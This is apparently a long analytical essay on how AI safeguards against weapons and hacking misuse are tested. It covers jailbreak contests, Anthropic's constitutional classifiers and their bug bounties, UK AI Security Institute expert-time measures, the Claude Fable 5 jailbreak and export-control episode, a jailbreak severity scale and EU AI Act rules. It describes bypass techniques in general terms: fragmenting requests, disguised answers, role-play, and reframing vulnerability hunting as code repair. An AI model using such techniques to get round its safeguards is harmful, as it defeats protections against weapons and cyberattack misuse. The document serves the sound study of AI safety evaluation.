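Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* clearly labels its measure as the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons requests, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. Like any one-try rate, these figures allow a wide range of success rates over repeated tries. Ten independent tries could succeed on anywhere from 1.4% to 13% of chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra.

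Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models and can adapt their attacks to the models' answers. In a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of them broke a model. People broke all 24 ranked models, with success rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, because a contestant needs only one successful attack, not a universal jailbreak.

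## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has repeatedly paid people to break its *constitutional classifiers*, safeguards meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results have repeatedly changed what Anthropic could claim. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the safeguards in January 2025 with a test on computer-generated jailbreaks and a bug bounty. A public contest followed within days, and later tests used new designs and different attackers.

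### How the classifiers work

The classifiers take their name from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes harmful and harmless requests in every category of the constitution, then answers them.
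2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers train language models on all this text, plus a stock of ordinary harmless text, to tell harmful content from harmless.

To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

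One classifier reads the user's input. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The second classifier therefore has to judge an unfinished answer. For an answer of T tokens, its training mainly reduces the sum

error(y, p₁) + error(y, p₂) + … + error(y, p_T)

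where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. As training goes on, pₜ gradually becomes the highest estimate so far, because the system can't take back a decision to stop.

The classifiers are meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, not every harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable help with almost every step of making a weapon. If a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They use a similar calculation, which they call illustrative. This kind of calculation probably overstates the protection, because an attacker who is missing one step can try another jailbreak or look elsewhere.

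### Blocking 95% of synthetic jailbreaks

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined ten questions about chemical weapons with jailbreak techniques from published research and their own red-teaming. They discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. They also set aside 5,681 prompts built from techniques they had not used to train the classifiers.

The classifiers reduced the success rate of the jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

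This is good evidence that the classifiers stop most attacks of these kinds with tolerable drawbacks. But the result is an average over static attacks, and about one in 23 still worked. The VentureBeat headline *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* leaves out which jailbreaks were tested. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single text transformation got answers to all ten questions. That finding is more directly relevant to universal jailbreaks, but nobody had adapted these attacks to the finished classifiers.

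### The bug bounty

People had already attacked an earlier prototype for two months in a bug bounty that Anthropic ran through the security company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The usual summary is "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That estimate may be too high because it relies partly on what participants reported.

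Participants had to find one jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail of answers from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Even these figures may overstate how well the attacks worked, because in many of the best reports participants had satisfied the grader by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

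One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed this error.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The system failed by that standard, as more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

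The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so the result is weak evidence about a product that people would want to use. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this refusal rate was impractical, but still conclude that "defending against universal jailbreaks while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable". Their evidence for defending against universal jailbreaks comes mostly from people attacking the prototype. Those people never attacked the later system that provides the evidence for practical deployment.

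### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case. The borderline jailbreak needed adjustments for some questions and parts of the answer for the last one. The other two participants used methods that did not count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful techniques included disguised text, role-play and harmless substitutes for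 dangerous words, so the winners did not need an entirely new kind of attack.

Anthropic had warned in its original post that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, and claimed only that finding one would take far more effort. The demonstration confirmed the warning and gave a rough measure of the effort, since 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total.

A real attacker could continue for longer than seven days, but Anthropic points out two ways in which the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could patch them and investigate users who were repeatedly flagged.

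### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in pieces through a longer text. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question, which the output classifier never received.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and the answer together. This made the safeguard 50% more expensive, so they added a cheaper classifier to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's own internal signals. It costs almost nothing because the model computes those signals anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic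 to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that one of them alone would miss. Cunningham and colleagues built this version for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 also have classifier safeguards.

Participants in further bounties attacked each design with eight questions. An attack is a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets at least half the detail an unguarded model gives on six or more questions, and a universal jailbreak if it does so on all eight.

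| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The result in the first row differs from that of the original bounty, in which participants found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. Participants found four in the rebuilt version of the same design, and reported an average of 27 hours' work each.

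Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of any system they tested. The numbers are too small to establish that. If the final version were as weak as the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage design, participants would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, and Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the second and third designs.

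Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final version's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time they observed. But a single discovery time will usually be longer than the shortest of 13, even if every vulnerability is equally hard to find.

The evidence that the final version needs less computing power is much stronger. It uses 3.5% as much as the rebuilt 2025 design. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

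The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. The attack that got through the final version got answers to at least six of the eight questions, or 75%. Timm and colleagues use the same 75% threshold in FAR.AI's leaderboard, although they grade differently.

### What hours of failed attack prove

Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage design without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The clean bounty result was therefore accurate for its participants and their methods, but it did not show that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

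Total hours can also mislead readers about how long one attacker would need. The 4,720 hours in the first bounty come to about 26 hours per active participant, slightly less than the 27 hours that successful attackers later needed on the rebuilt design. Thousands of hours split among hundreds of people are not equivalent to thousands of hours of work by one skilled person, because a long attack builds on what the attacker has learned. Many participants may have spent most of their time discovering the same dead ends.

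If successes arrive at a constant average rate, the 3/n rule applies to hours. No success in the first bounty's 4,720 hours is then consistent with a rate of up to about one success per 1,600 hours. The public demonstration a few weeks later produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a rate well below that limit. The systems and participants differed, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that the two results don't conflict.

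Failed attempts are some evidence that an amateur who spends a weekend trying an old jailbreak would also fail, and many would-be criminals may be no more capable. Readers can judge how far this evidence extends only if the report describes the attackers' skills, tools, rewards and information about the system, and how many hours each person spent. Sharma and colleagues report much of this. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, announced an automated search method that can defeat even the best-defended systems, including these classifiers.

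### Expert time as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute measures a system's resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system, because a publicly known attack worked. They needed more than seven hours for the second and had to develop a new attack.

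This measure has an advantage over counting hours of failed attempts, because a success after seven hours proves that seven hours can be enough for someone with the same skills and tools. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own team. The seven hours presumably exclude the two years the team had already spent learning to attack such systems.

In a talk that month, Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, called the measure "pretty rough". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures for a single model that range from about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to about five hours for biological misuse. Figures for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies's team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

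The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change from minutes to hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but the figure compares one attack on each of two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it can't show how much safeguards have improved in general. The Institute stresses that progress has been uneven and attributes it mainly to how much companies invest in defences, rather than to more capable models. In a public contest, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

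Newer results show no steady rise in the time experts need to develop a jailbreak. The Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, which is probably the same result. These figures are for hacking, so they can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology.

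OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Yet the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. A large search by a developer can therefore miss attacks that a few experts find quickly. These findings also bear on the leaderboard's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, although FAR.AI tested the model after these fixes.

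Expert time leaves out other costs, such as computing power and paid access, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives its results in dollars. Expert time also does not measure danger. The Institute cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

### Whether jailbreaks weaken the answers

A developer might accept some successful jailbreaks if they made the model much less competent, an effect known as the *jailbreak tax*. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the 2025 design. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They were not very reassured by these drops, because the difference between the two suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

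Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and asked each question in ten ways, as an attacker might. They compared each model's best score under a jailbreak with its score without one.

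The average loss was 33.1% of the original score for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Stronger models are better at decoding disguised questions, which explains much of the difference. Longer jailbreaks generally caused larger losses, as did questions that required more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall.

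A capable attacker would probably lose even less than 7.7%, because that figure is an average over 28 jailbreaks and an attacker can choose the best one. Most of the jailbreaks either failed to get past Anthropic's classifiers or substantially weakened the model. The closest competitor to the Institute's automated attack lowered the score by 10% to 14%, and some complicated disguises lowered it by about a third. The Institute's attack lowered it by less than 5% on each of the three models that had the classifiers, and by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at its highest effort. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not weaken the model any further.

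Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that when developers make a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, they not count on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's ability. Their evidence covers only Claude models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and longer tasks may be different. When a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent in a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. But Penligent reports that the jailbreaks the Institute found for GPT-5.6 worked on long hacking tasks and did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

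## Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak reported after launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards modelled on its constitutional classifiers, and reported that participants in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Three days later, the US government issued an order over a jailbreak that an outside expert found easy, and Anthropic withdrew the model in response. Both findings can be true because the bounty and the jailbreak involved different kinds of request.

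### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

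In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, those hours came from the public part of the bounty, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic had given Opus 4.8 the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, but it acknowledges that the two systems were not identical. Participants in the public part made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Participants in the private part attacked Fable 5 itself and found no jailbreak of any kind in 2,000 submissions.

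In the card, Anthropic estimates that the public part involved "on the order of 1,000 hours" of attacks, an average of one attempt every 36 seconds. If each private submission took as long, the private part involved about 20 hours of attacks on Fable 5. By the 3/n rule, the rate of universal jailbreaks could be as high as one per 330 hours in the public part and one per seven hours in the private part.

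Unlike real attackers, participants in both parts also couldn't connect their own software to the model to automate attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them. Anthropic lists these limits in the card, but press reports failed even to distinguish between the models. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Fable 5 itself had undergone over 1,000 hours of external red-teaming.

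An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name tested Fable 5 with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about hacking. But the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got the model to answer requests of the same general kind. After about two more days, its red team could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a long one. The Institute warned that these results were interim and that the times should not be compared with those from its tests of other models. Still, they show that the clean result against static attacks revealed little about how well the model would resist skilled people who could adapt.

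Anthropic disclosed in the launch post that the Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. But SecurityWeek reported that independent red-teaming had failed to find "critical bypasses", a broader claim than Anthropic had made.

There is better evidence that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages per task and start again when blocked. The attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, with each model using its own safeguards. The security company Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, but needed five days to adapt its method to the final version.

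"No universal jailbreak found" therefore means that no tester had found one technique that unlocked most or all of the hacking tasks. The statement would still be true if a technique unlocked only one task, or if the classifiers let through less harmful requests that they were also supposed to block.

### The first disputed bypass

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write prompts. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, screenshots showed answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

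Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, which is possible with nearly every language model, but the classifiers work separately and were still running. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Pliny counted a jailbreak as successful if the model gave any answer it was supposed to refuse, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with a serious attack. Anthropic's criterion is more relevant for judging danger, but outsiders had to trust the company's claim that the answers did not meet it.

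### Amazon's report and the export controls

The next report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes a description of the work by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and examined the findings. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary code repair. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, using a manual process with several steps.

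Fortune (2026) reports that after a call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, officials told Anthropic on June 12 to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

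Accounts of the negotiations differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign of seeing a national security threat. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Both sides may be describing the same calls, since Fortune, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued to senior officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak.

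The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

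Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws that Fable 5 found. This is strong evidence that the material in Amazon's report was of little use to an attacker.

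The finding that other models could match the answers Amazon obtained is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Less capable models can find many known or deliberately planted flaws, so a test on such flaws can't show whether the technique would also have given access to Fable 5's unusual ability to find difficult ones. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it doesn't report trying the technique on harder code. Such a test would have addressed the government's concern more directly than the comparison with other models did.

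Moussouris thought the behaviour should not have caused alarm. According to Kahn (2026), she found the technique easy but argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Willison agreed, since security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. A model can hardly repair a flaw without identifying it, so a classifier that reliably stopped it from identifying flaws would also stop it from repairing them. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work backwards from a repair to an exploit, but the people who maintain the code still need the repair.

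The government's letter gave no technical details of its concern, so its reasoning has to be inferred. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards, and a large technology company was now reporting that a simple change of wording got around them. Officials had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one, and hundreds of millions of people would still have access to the model while they waited. These are good reasons to demand an urgent investigation but weaker grounds for a withdrawal, because nobody had publicly shown that the technique gave an attacker anything dangerous.

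Anthropic also objected that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, companies could hardly release new ones. The objection is plausible because the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025.

Anthropic explains the episode by what it calls a *safety margin*. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak can get past the outermost blocks without reaching anything dangerous. On this account, Amazon's technique entered the margin, while the bounty participants had to complete attacks well inside it. Amazon's report does not contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks. But the system card also says that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult", which is true only of the more harmful tasks.

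### Blocking the technique in over 99% of cases

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic does not say how many cases it tested, who wrote them, or whether they included new wordings or different code. The number matters because a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. One failure in 200 trials would give a block rate of 99.5% but would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%.

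A larger test of the same technique would still provide little evidence about altered versions of it. Anthropic built the classifier in response to this technique, so a high score mainly confirms that the fix worked. The defended KataGo's perfect record against its old attacker was the same kind of result. The classifier may also stop some variations, because Anthropic aimed it at a behaviour and not just a form of words. To find out, testers could give skilled attackers the new classifier and ask them to get the same help in other ways. They could then report the attackers' success rate and the time they needed.

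Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Readers need one to judge the 99%, since a classifier that blocked every request to repair code would stop Amazon's technique every time. These extra false alarms were probably hard to avoid because the technique so closely resembled ordinary work.

### The view of the government's testers

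Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion. It doesn't include a threat model, a success rate or the number of hours CAISI's researchers spent testing, so readers can't tell which attackers the safeguards are supposed to be strong against.

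CAISI's opinion covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If Anthropic has summarised it fairly, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a security threat less than three weeks earlier. CAISI may have meant that the safeguards resist serious hacking requests, a claim that Amazon's report doesn't contradict. CAISI's support is a good reason to doubt that Fable 5 was easy to misuse for major attacks, but "extraordinarily strong" is not a measurement and can't show that a determined attacker would fail.

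### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

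An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
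| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software.

An attack success rate measures how often a technique works, while the CJS scale mainly measures how much harm a success could do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, even if its success rate were the same, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

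The scale would not have settled the argument over Amazon's report. The technique was easy to use and, once published, easy to find. But if it offered no capability gain, as Anthropic maintains, those facts would not count and the technique would be rated CJS-0. If it could have unlocked Fable 5's rarer abilities, it might have been rated near the top of the scale. An assessor would have to test it on difficult code to find out whether it could. It matters who does the assessment, because the developer has an interest in a low score.

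A severity level also applies only to a jailbreak that somebody has found. It doesn't measure how many others exist or how long they would take to find, so a developer that reports only minor jailbreaks still needs to show how hard people looked for serious ones.

### Changes to Fable's safeguards since July

At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reduced false alarms, first by narrowing the biology classifier so that it would catch far fewer harmless requests.

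With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic changed which cybersecurity requests it blocks. All users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. In tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which the new policy allows. A count of jailbreaks can therefore fall because the rules have changed, even if the model gives the same answers.

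Anthropic's main safety claim also became weaker. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In the Fable 5.1 card, it says that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Its example of a critical jailbreak is a technique that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that offers attackers a large gain. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not be critical, so a developer could know of one and still truthfully report no critical jailbreak. Trajectory Labs looked for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and found none.

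In the other ten possible breaks, the testers split each task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them without detecting the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models alone could have done about as well. Testers could check this by giving them the same tasks without Fable 5.1's answers.

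Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch and resist Anthropic's automated attacker about equally well, though they may be less robust against other attacks.

In the same card, Anthropic says it does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin while it works on robustness and false alarms. As a result, the safeguards still block more defensive coding than those on Claude Opus 5 do.

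## What standards and laws ask developers to show

Anthropic largely decided for itself what to claim about Fable 5's safeguards, and it made a weaker claim about Fable 5.1. Regulators and research groups have begun to set out what evidence should support such claims. European rules and British guidance call for tests against attackers, but they mostly let developers decide how capable the attacker should be and what counts as a pass.

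### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs of Article 15. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's "use, outputs or performance". The threats it lists include poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

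The distinction between paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 is close to the one between average-case and worst-case robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness in much the same way, and associates non-adversarial robustness with distribution shift. A good score on ImageNet-C could support a claim under paragraph 4 but would be almost irrelevant to paragraph 5.

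Neither paragraph 4 nor paragraph 5 names a test or sets a pass mark, and the measures against adversarial examples are required only "where appropriate". Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Benchmarks suit paragraph 4 better than paragraph 5, because attackers can adapt to a defence and conditions such as fog can't. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the detail.

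Those standards are late, which is one reason Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also blames delays in setting up national oversight. The new dates, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, depend on the kind of system:

- From December 2, 2027, Article 15 will cover stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The original date was August 2, 2026.
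- From August 2, 2028, it will cover high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

The same regulation added a ban, which applies from December 2, 2026, on AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification".

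That phrase is a rough threat model. The attacker may use any trick that the developer could have foreseen, but presumably may not retrain the model. A low failure rate on ordinary requests would not show that safeguards meet this description. Tests with known jailbreaks and obvious variations on them might be enough until somebody reports a new jailbreak, which the developer then has to address.

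### Adversarial pressure in the EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers the Office's "first tool of choice".

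Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a Commission page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Developers must test this with state-of-the-art techniques. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to justify releasing a model, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already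 assessed or the developer has looked for qualified outsiders and found none.

The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, though it never uses the word "adaptive". Researchers have regarded testing against static attacks as the bare minimum since at least 2019. A developer that tested its safeguards only on a fixed list of old jailbreaks would therefore struggle to show that it had followed the code.

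The chapter defines model thieves much more precisely than jailbreakers. Developers must protect their models from theft by outside groups, which the glossary describes as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million to spend on the operation, and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. For jailbreaks, each developer writes its own scenarios, so two companies can both report that their safeguards are "sufficiently robust" when one has in mind a casual user and the other a team of specialists.

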